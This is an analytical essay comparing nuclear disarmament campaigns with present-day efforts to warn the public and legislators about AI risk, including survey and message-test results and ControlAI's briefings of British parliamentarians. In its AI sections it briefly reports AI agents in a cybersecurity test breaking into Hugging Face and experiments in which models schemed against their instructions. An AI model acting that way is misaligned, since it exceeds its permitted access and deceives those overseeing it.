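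Other officials preferred to take over the campaign's language. Maar found their memos in Reagan's presidential library. On 16 April 1982, Red Cavaney, a White House aide, warned that it would be very difficult to "totally neutralize" the movement and advised colleagues not to deride people whose beliefs might have moral roots. Another aide, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to adopt the word "freeze".

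In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the previous summer as a "uniquely effective reply" to freeze advocates. Maar argues that the proposal took momentum away from the campaign because it too promised safety from nuclear war. If so, the freeze helped to bring about a new weapons programme, an outcome no campaigner wanted. But the idea also suited Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, so he might have announced it anyway.

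Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and trust in any agreement with Moscow fell. Press coverage of the freeze declined after that year. The Democrats included the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election by a wide margin.

### Did the freeze change policy?

The two superpowers never negotiated a freeze. The argument that the campaign mattered anyway rests on a change in Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors made but later signed one himself. Several things could have caused that change, but the order of events rules some out.

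| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1981 | Reagan commits to talks on missiles in Europe, after a visit from the West German chancellor |
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrap theirs (the "zero option") |
| March 1982 | Kennedy and Hatfield introduce the freeze resolution |
| April 1982 | Reagan begins saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
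| June 1982 | Talks on long-range weapons open; the freeze campaign rallies in New York |
| November 1983 | NATO rehearses a nuclear war in the exercise Able Archer 83 |
| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on the superpowers' "common interests" |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles |

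Wittner makes the fullest case that the freeze campaign influenced Reagan. Reagan first used his new language on nuclear war in a broadcast five weeks after the resolution reached Congress, and in the same broadcast he told protesters, "I'm with you." Six weeks later he announced a date for talks on long-range weapons. Former officials have admitted that the campaign worried them. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. McFarlane told Wittner in 1999 that it had threatened both congressional support for new weapons and Reagan's re-election in 1984.

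Memories like these can become exaggerated over time, but the 1982 memos, written during the events, show the same worry. Cavaney wrote his the day before Reagan's broadcast. The memos are strong evidence that the freeze changed how the administration talked, but weaker evidence that it changed weapons policy, since Cavaney was giving advice on public relations. Secretary of State George Shultz recorded a remark that bears more directly on policy. "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," Reagan told him in autumn 1983, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they abolish all nuclear weapons.

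Historians disagree about how much influence the campaign had. Maar, David Meyer and David Cortright side with Wittner, while J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson argue that it had little. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's documentary history, took a middle position, calling the movement one of several important factors. He thought most leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear policy.

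Pressure from allies explains Reagan's first return to arms talks better than the freeze campaign does. Reagan later recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that his first secretary of state wanted negotiations "fairly soon", partly because of opinion in West Germany and other European countries. Reagan committed to negotiations in May 1981, ten months before the freeze reached Congress. But the European governments were facing large protests against new American missiles, so the pressure came partly from another antinuclear movement, which had more effect here than the freeze campaign did.

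Even the zero option may not have been sincere. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, said at the Wilson Center event that the administration expected the Soviets to refuse it and made the offer to win public support for deploying the missiles. He agreed that officials responded to the movement every day, but remembered two sides competing for public opinion, with the government far from helpless.

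Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* puts the turning point later and attributes it to a war scare. In autumn 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town, and attended a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war. The Soviets then put some nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert during Able Archer 83. Fischer argues that these events frightened Reagan into seeking better relations, and rejects the idea that he was simply preparing for an election. A review published by the Hoover Institution disputes that there was a reversal. The review traces most of the January 1984 speech to things Reagan had said in the 1970s, when he already planned to build up American strength before negotiating.

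A declassified 1990 American report, described in the History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared*, concluded that the exercise may have put relations "on a hair trigger". Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Soviet-bloc archives to show that leaders in Moscow were not seriously alarmed. Their alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Miles traces most claims of a near-war to one KGB defector. His findings undermine the claim that war was close, but they weaken Fischer's thesis less, because it depends on what Reagan believed. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them.

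Reagan's words of April 1982 came a year and a half before the war scare, so the scare cannot explain them. Nor can Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. But Gorbachev is easily the best explanation for the treaties, because he accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Wittner replies that the Western peace movement converted Gorbachev, who met its leaders and credited antiwar organisations with shaping his thinking. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue and good reason to flatter Western activists, and by then the freeze campaign was in decline.

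The freeze therefore probably softened Reagan's language and may have hurried the talks of 1982, but there is little sign that it produced the treaties that followed. We can't observe how the decade would have gone without Forsberg, and experiments on protest measure the opinions of ordinary people, so they cannot show what a president would have done. Public pressure did have one lasting, indirect effect. The 1987 treaty was essentially the zero option, an offer made to calm the public that became hard to withdraw once a Soviet leader accepted it. Most of the credit for that belongs to the European protesters.

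### A treaty without the nuclear-armed states

The end of the Cold War shrank nuclear arsenals but did not eliminate them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five nuclear powers had promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, while other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. But the treaty's review conferences and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva both work by consensus, so any nuclear-armed member can block an agreement. The Conference on Disarmament has produced no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

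An international doctors' group started ICAN in Australia in 2007. It followed the example of earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, in which sympathetic governments wrote bans without waiting for the largest military powers. ICAN and its allies also shifted the debate from strategy, where nuclear-armed states could claim special knowledge, to burns and famine. Doctors, relief agencies and small countries could speak about these with equal authority.

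Three governments hosted conferences on these humanitarian effects. Norway's, in Oslo in March 2013, drew 127 states, and relief experts told them that no country or agency could cope with the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. Mexico hosted 146 states in February 2014, and the conference chair called for a binding ban. The Vienna conference that December drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain for the first time. Austria ended the meeting with a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states eventually joined it.

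Supporters of a ban now had a majority, and they shifted venue to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. That October, the United States had written to its NATO allies urging them to vote no, and had warned that a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning and training.

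The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Singapore abstained, and the Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the treaty ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

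The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth state ratified it. By the end of November 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Together, the parties and signatories are a majority of the world's countries. No nuclear-armed state has joined. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have also stayed out, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

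### Stigma and finance

ICAN did not expect the nuclear powers to sign first. Its theory is that a ban stigmatizes the weapons, so that banks stop financing the companies that make them and politicians in allied countries find them harder to defend. The model is the 1997 landmine ban, which the United States never joined, though it stopped producing landmines in the same decade. But stigma can fade when a country feels threatened. The United States sent landmines to Ukraine in 2024, and the next year Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

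There is some evidence that the nuclear ban treaty affects investors. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in Europe, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. The timing is consistent with the treaty having an influence, since the announcement came six months after the vote in New York. But Norway's state fund began excluding such companies more than a decade before the treaty existed, so some investors acted without a ban. The treaty also does not mention finance, so campaigners against these investments rely on a clause that forbids parties to assist anyone in a prohibited activity.

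Selling shares also does little to stop a weapon. Most of the companies are large defence contractors that sell to governments, and other investors can buy the shares a pension fund sells. No government is known to have delayed a nuclear weapon because its contractor could not raise money. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some European funds have relaxed their rules on arms companies in general.

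Parliaments have used the treaty more than courts have, and no court has ordered a nuclear-armed state to change its arsenal because of it. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament voted in 2018 to tell their government to join, but the government declined and confirmed its decision in 2024. Australia's Labor Party also promised in 2018 to sign once in power. It has governed since 2022 and has not signed, though it switched from voting against the treaty at the UN to abstaining. These intermediate outcomes show that campaigners got countries to consider a question they had previously treated as closed.

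American officials seem to have taken the threat of stigma seriously. In October 2020, as the treaty neared its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it, telling them they had made a strategic error and urging them to withdraw. Governments rarely lobby so openly against something they consider harmless, although sending a letter takes little effort.

Critics object that the treaty binds only countries that had no nuclear weapons. Almost all of its parties had already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to acquire any. South Africa, a party that once had the bomb, dismantled its weapons more than twenty-five years before the ban. The treaty has therefore not removed any warheads. The objection would be at least as strong against a treaty on superintelligence that left out the countries able to build it.

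Supporters can point to the treaty's new duties, which bar parties from hosting another country's weapons and require them to help people harmed by nuclear use or testing on their territory. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the parties agreed to set up an international mechanism for helping victims but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Such help matters to people like Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian whose father was blinded by British tests in 1953, whether or not any arsenal shrinks. The parties, none of which practises deterrence, also condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

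### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The older forums are doing no better. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972. President Donald Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits while they negotiated a replacement. The last three reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the number to grow.

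On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated the line Reagan first used in 1982, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). One hint of movement was that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that America and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

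Daryl Kimball is unimpressed, pointing out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Forsberg could tell each superpower that a freeze would leave it level with its rival. But China's arsenal is still far smaller than the American and Russian ones, so a freeze now would leave China with the kind of inferiority that Reagan, rightly or wrongly, said he was refusing.

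## Reaching the public: the Existential Risk Observatory and tests of messages

Americans already feared nuclear war when the freeze campaign asked for their votes, but campaigners on AI faced a public that rarely connected the technology with human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small group that started in the Netherlands in 2021, tries to make that connection better known. The group believes people must know about a danger before governments will regulate it.

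The group first aimed to raise the number of articles on existential risk in Dutch national newspapers by a quarter. In 2021 those papers printed seven articles about existential risk from AI without its help. The group placed two more, in *De Telegraaf* and *Het Parool*, after hiring a freelance publicist and finding academics to write with. It has since published in *Time*, organised a conference and held a drinks evening where researchers could meet journalists. It also proposes a conditional treaty, under which countries would oversee the training of the most powerful AI models and halt it if their AI safety institutes judged the risk of losing control too high.

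The two Dutch articles would not have existed without the group, but its influence on readers is less clear. The group cited research in which 15 to 20 percent of readers changed their opinion after reading an opinion piece, with about half of the changes lasting. Many newspaper readers skip the opinion pages, however, so the combined readership of 1.2 million that the group claimed is a poor guide to how many people the articles reached.

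### Before-and-after tests

The group tested whether such articles work. In the first round, in December 2022, 500 American and Dutch people took part in ten surveys of 50 people each. They answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video about the danger of AI. Among other things, the group asked them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century and to give the percentage chance that AI would do so.

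On average, 40 percent of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher, with a range of 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven new items, and also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The approximate results for six of the items were as follows:

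| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with the AI critic Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |

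The seventh item was an article in *Time* by the group's own director, Otto Barten, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It raised the average estimate by only about 4 points, the same as the Fox article. Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting down AI development altogether, raised the estimate the most.

The group suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with roughly 58 percent for Fox. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video, for example, was about the White House's response to concerns over AI. To separate trust from content, the group would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names. Only 50 people saw each item, so each result also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and small differences in the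 table mean little.

Neither round had a control group of people who answered the same questions twice but read about something else in between. This matters most for the list of three events, because the Observatory counted people as more aware if they moved AI up the list but as unchanged if they moved it down. Careless answers could therefore raise the score but never lower it, and a control group would show how much of the 40 percent came from careless answers. The average estimates are less vulnerable because random rises and falls tend to cancel out.

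Two problems would remain even with a control group. Participants had just read that AI might kill everyone, so they could guess which answer the researchers hoped for, and the article was still fresh in their minds when they answered. Asking them again a month later, as part of a survey on several subjects, would help with both.

Later tests have some of the same faults. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 people at a Harvard book talk rose from 50 to 70 percent. The study again had no control group, and the audience had chosen to come. For comparison, Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that among Americans asked about extinction from AI by 2100, the median estimate was about 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent.

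### From 7 percent to 34 percent

The group also uses its question about three events to track awareness among the American public. It counts people as aware if they name AI in any of their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. The question doesn't mention AI, so the measure includes only people who think of it unprompted.

By this measure, awareness was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The first two figures come from the answers people gave in the message tests before they read anything.

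The score mixes awareness with belief. Someone who has read *Superintelligence* and thinks it is wrong would probably list other dangers and count as unaware, while someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still put AI third and count as aware. Barten calls the method rough and notes that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously.

The December 2025 survey had 300 participants. For a result of 24 percent, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300), or about 2.5 percentage points. Doubling that gives a margin of about 5 points either way, so the survey is consistent with a true figure anywhere from 19 to 29 percent.

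The size of the 2026 sample is uncertain. The group's announcement again gives it as 300, but most of the description repeats the December 2025 post word for word, and it refers to "four surveys" before listing five results. If the sample was 300, chance alone would produce a ten-point change less than one time in a hundred. If it was 150, chance would do so about three times in a hundred. The latest rise is therefore probably real among the kind of people who take these surveys, but the rise from 12 to 15 percent could easily be due to chance.

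The people surveyed may not resemble the rest of the country. The group recruits through Prolific, a website whose members take surveys for small payments, and accepts only American adults who are fluent in English. The margin of error does not account for this. The trend would still be informative if Prolific's members had always been unusual in the same way, but they may have changed. Prolific now also supplies people to AI developers to judge the output of their models, which gives some members more reason to think about AI. Others may paste open-ended questions into a chatbot, which would readily list AI among the causes of extinction. Both would raise the figure over time.

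Other polls give some support to the trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. If the Observatory reported its results by political leaning, readers could see whether the rise it found is equally one-sided.

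Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, about twice the share who name it unprompted. But people who say they are concerned may not treat the issue as a priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, yet only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. This is a problem for the theory that awareness leads to regulation, because politicians can safely ignore a fear that does not affect anyone's vote.

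### What raised awareness?

The Observatory attributed the increase between December 2022 and April 2023 to news coverage of ChatGPT, not to its own work. OpenAI had released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and at least 80 percent of the people in each April survey had heard of it. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development also made headlines in March 2023, and the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of the ChatGPT coverage.

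The group suspects that rapid progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" contributed to the rise in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing fits the jump from 24 to 34 percent, but such incidents cannot explain the rise from 15 to 24 percent, which came before them.

It is also unclear how many people noticed. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that an American opinion-research firm held in July and August. Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before they arrived. Prolific's members may follow technology news more closely than these participants, and the summer's other stories may have reached more people. Prominent researchers were also giving warnings. In September, Chivers' *Top AI pioneers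 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The group's articles probably explain very little of the national trend. Ten percent of American adults is more than 25 million people, far more than a few opinion pieces are likely to have persuaded. The articles might have had an indirect effect by encouraging other journalists to cover the subject, but a national survey cannot detect that. The group could test for this by offering articles to local newspapers in randomly chosen cities and comparing awareness there and elsewhere.

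### Which messages move people to act?

Given the gap between worry and votes, some campaigners doubt that extinction is the right subject to raise with the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared existential risk with five other themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. They wrote three short messages on each theme and tested the 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

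Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth.

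The method only ranks messages, and some message must always lose, so it cannot show that warnings about extinction have no effect or that messages about jobs would lead anyone to sign anything. Participants also predicted their own behaviour, which people often do badly. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and thought retraining was their own responsibility.

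Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a poorly written message could have done the same for extinction. Most of the team work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI risk, and the test supports the strategy they recommend.

The results of a newer randomised trial were similar for extinction but different for jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that environmental harm scored highest at 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and extinction lowest at 14. The American test did not include the environment.

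A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab rescaled its results. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act, and the real gap may be smaller than it looks. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The number of signatures after each message would be better evidence than the index, but the essay gives only the total. The Lab warned in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

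Messages about jobs can backfire too. In an experiment across several countries, political messages about the economic effects of AI shifted people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take part in political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The team accept that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. The nuclear freeze campaign counts against the first reason, since a million people marched in New York against a danger that could have killed them all. The team reply that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, the lack of an example weakens extinction messages more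 than people's reluctance to think about death does.

The Engagious focus groups fit this explanation. Participants heard scripts about AI and recorded their reactions moment by moment on a dial. In July, the firm used warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to make catastrophe seem plausible. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer struck them as far-fetched. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the groups were small and the firm also changed other parts of the script. But it suggests that tests from before the summer of 2026 may underestimate how well extinction messages could work now.

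### Nearer harms or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms people already care about and direct the resulting public pressure towards rules that also cover larger dangers. For example, anger over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also help with a model that might escape human control.

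In Britain, a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Her case helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The risk of extinction has drawn few people into politics, whereas more than 800 American community groups are organising against data centres.

People want a remedy for the harm that moved them. Neighbours who defeat a data centre have protected their water and electricity bills, but the company can build somewhere else. Parents may be satisfied with an age limit, and workers with compensation. None of these demands requires restricting superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their strategy could stall at shallow measures such as parental controls, and that companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

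The case for naming extinction is that it points directly to the policy campaigners want. In the Observatory's surveys, people who name AI as an extinction risk often support a government-mandated pause. This does not prove that awareness causes the support, since people who already distrust AI may be more likely both to name extinction and to want AI stopped. Some people who do not name extinction also support a pause. Barten wrote in December 2025 that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

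Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about jobs also risk their credibility. Opponents can call their concern about jobs a pretext, and supporters who joined to protect their jobs may feel misled when the demands change.

The better choice probably depends on the policy. Engagious found that participants supported six specific measures, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those measures can leave extinction out. A treaty to halt the development of superintelligence would give up large economic benefits, and worries about chatbots and children seem unlikely to justify that. The audience matters too. A group that needs only fifty committed volunteers can use a message that most people dislike, and legislators who get a full briefing may react to "extinction" differently from survey participants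 who read one sentence.

Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about AI catastrophe and warning about AI's immediate harms, because talking about catastrophe does not seem to reduce concern about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This counters the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present injustice, at least for public worry, though the experiments did not measure whether anyone acted.

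Engagious recommends combining both approaches, starting with jobs, children and privacy, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raising catastrophe and asking for regulation. A fair test of that order against the alternatives would require a randomised trial in which people hear about nearer harms, extinction or both. Each person could then choose whether to sign two real petitions, one for safety testing and the other for an international halt to superintelligence. If people who heard only about nearer harms signed only the safety-testing petition, campaigners who want a halt would have to talk about extinction at some point, even if they lost supporters by doing so.

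## Briefing legislators one by one: ControlAI in Britain and the Center for AI Policy in Washington

A public petition changes the law only if legislators act on it, and legislators are few enough for a small group to meet in person. Two organisations have tried to warn them about AI this way. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, began briefing British parliamentarians in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had already started in Washington, where it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, but it ran out of money and closed in 2025. Both spoke openly about catastrophe, which many AI policy groups were reluctant to do.

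ControlAI wants to create what it calls "common knowledge" of the danger. Members of parliament who privately fear AI may keep quiet because their colleagues seem unconcerned, when those colleagues may be silent for the same reason. ControlAI therefore asks each member it briefs to sign a public list, so that others can see they are not alone.

### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, at first looked for members with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so ControlAI began emailing members whether or not they had shown interest, and more agreed to meet than García Martínez had expected (García Martínez 2025, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*).

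Many parliamentarians did not answer the first or second email. García Martínez assumed that silence meant a full inbox and kept writing, and reports that nobody got angry and some members were grateful. Most needed the help, because an MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. More than 80 percent of the parliamentarians ControlAI met knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and they welcomed having 45 minutes to ask "silly questions".

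Two ControlAI staff usually attend. They begin with a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and they hand over the list of signatories. The list shows the member that the warning comes from Nobel laureates and the people building the technology, so the staff do not have to prove on the spot that AI might kill everyone.

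The staff then explain that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers do not fully understand them. They describe an experiment in which AI models schemed against their instructions. They point out that companies must show that bridges, medicines and aircraft are safe before the public uses them. To show that voters care, they bring newspaper cuttings, which members often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87 percent of British adults wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

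Some members suspect that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that scientists with no company to promote give the same warning, and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous, so García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. Doubts based on personal experience are harder to answer, such as those of a staff member who said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

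At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asks the member to sign a fixed text. The text cites the experts' warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the United Kingdom to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. ControlAI also asks for an introduction to a colleague.

ControlAI wants members who sign to go on to give speeches, write articles, ask parliamentary questions and propose amendments. It learned to mention these steps early after one member interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do."

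### The word "extinction"

Before the campaign began in earnest, ControlAI showed its statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff, who all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez admits to sometimes believing them. ControlAI kept the word anyway because the experts had used it and a handful of opinions seemed too few to justify changing the central message.

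The prediction was wrong. By mid-May 2025 about one in three lawmakers who had met ControlAI had signed the statement, and by early 2026 about one in two had. On 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

In the message tests on the American and British public, warnings about extinction ranked last. Legislators may have reacted differently because they heard a full explanation, or because the text let them quote experts without making the claim themselves. ControlAI never tried a version without the word "extinction" on any of them, so a milder text might have attracted more supporters.

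The rise from one in three to one in two has several possible causes. The staff improved with practice, and members found it easier to sign once colleagues had. Some people briefed in early 2025 probably signed months later, which would make the first figure too low. A growing share of meetings came through introductions from supporters, who presumably suggested colleagues likely to agree. Members who accept a meeting about AI risk are unusual, and ControlAI did not choose whom to brief at random, as it would have in a controlled trial.

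Briefings also cannot account for all the signatures. In an assessment of the campaign, lgonza, a member of a volunteer network called Torchbearer Community, and a colleague put the success rate at 48.5 percent and the number of meetings at more than 160. The rate leaves out members who signed by email or before their meeting began. If there were close to 160 meetings, they produced about 78 signatures, and about 47 other people signed without being persuaded in one. ControlAI estimates that 10,000 emails from its British subscribers brought in only five to ten supporters, so most of the other 37 or more probably followed colleagues or already agreed.

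This fits García Martínez's account of how the campaign grew. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, the next thirty or forty came steadily through successive briefings, and after that supporters began recruiting others. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the rate of new signatures had slowed. The campaign gained roughly seven or eight a month until it passed 100 in December 2025, then about five a month over the next five months. The most sympathetic members had probably signed by then, and ControlAI was turning to debates and amendments.

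### Was the campaign unusually efficient?

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's outreach among the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns they found in recent British politics. They disclose an obvious conflict of interest. Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff founded it, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They also published their figures, so anyone can redo the sums.

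One comparison covers ControlAI and eight other campaigns. One of the eight sought pledges from local councillors and another from voters, so neither recruited parliamentarians. The most useful comparisons are with three campaigns that asked members of Parliament to back a specific demand. Zero Hour wants a Climate and Nature Bill, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a binding climate law.

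ControlAI had about three staff working on British parliamentarians for 16 months and gained 125 signatories, or about 31 per staff-year. Zero Hour had one or two staff doing the same work and gained 246 signatories in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. The table shows signatories per staff-year for all four campaigns, first for all signatories and then for MPs alone.

| Campaign | Signatories | Parliamentary staff | All signatories per staff-year | MPs per staff-year |
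|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | about 3 | 31 | about 12 |
| Zero Hour | 246 in 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 in 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 in 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 | 6–12 |

ControlAI's figure of 31 falls in the middle of Zero Hour's range. It drops to 25 if the count starts in September 2024, the date García Martínez gives for the first briefings, instead of in December. ControlAI does worse than Zero Hour and the People's Pledge when only MPs, who have the final say on most laws, are counted. Only about 46 of the 650 MPs signed. Members of the Lords never face voters, so signing probably carries less risk for them, and members of the devolved legislatures cannot vote on a bill at Westminster.

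Comparing staff numbers alone, however, makes Zero Hour's results look more impressive than they were, because it also had 75,523 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs. Climate change was a familiar subject by 2020, and Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. lgonza's strongest point is that ControlAI reached a similar rate on a subject that most members had never considered.

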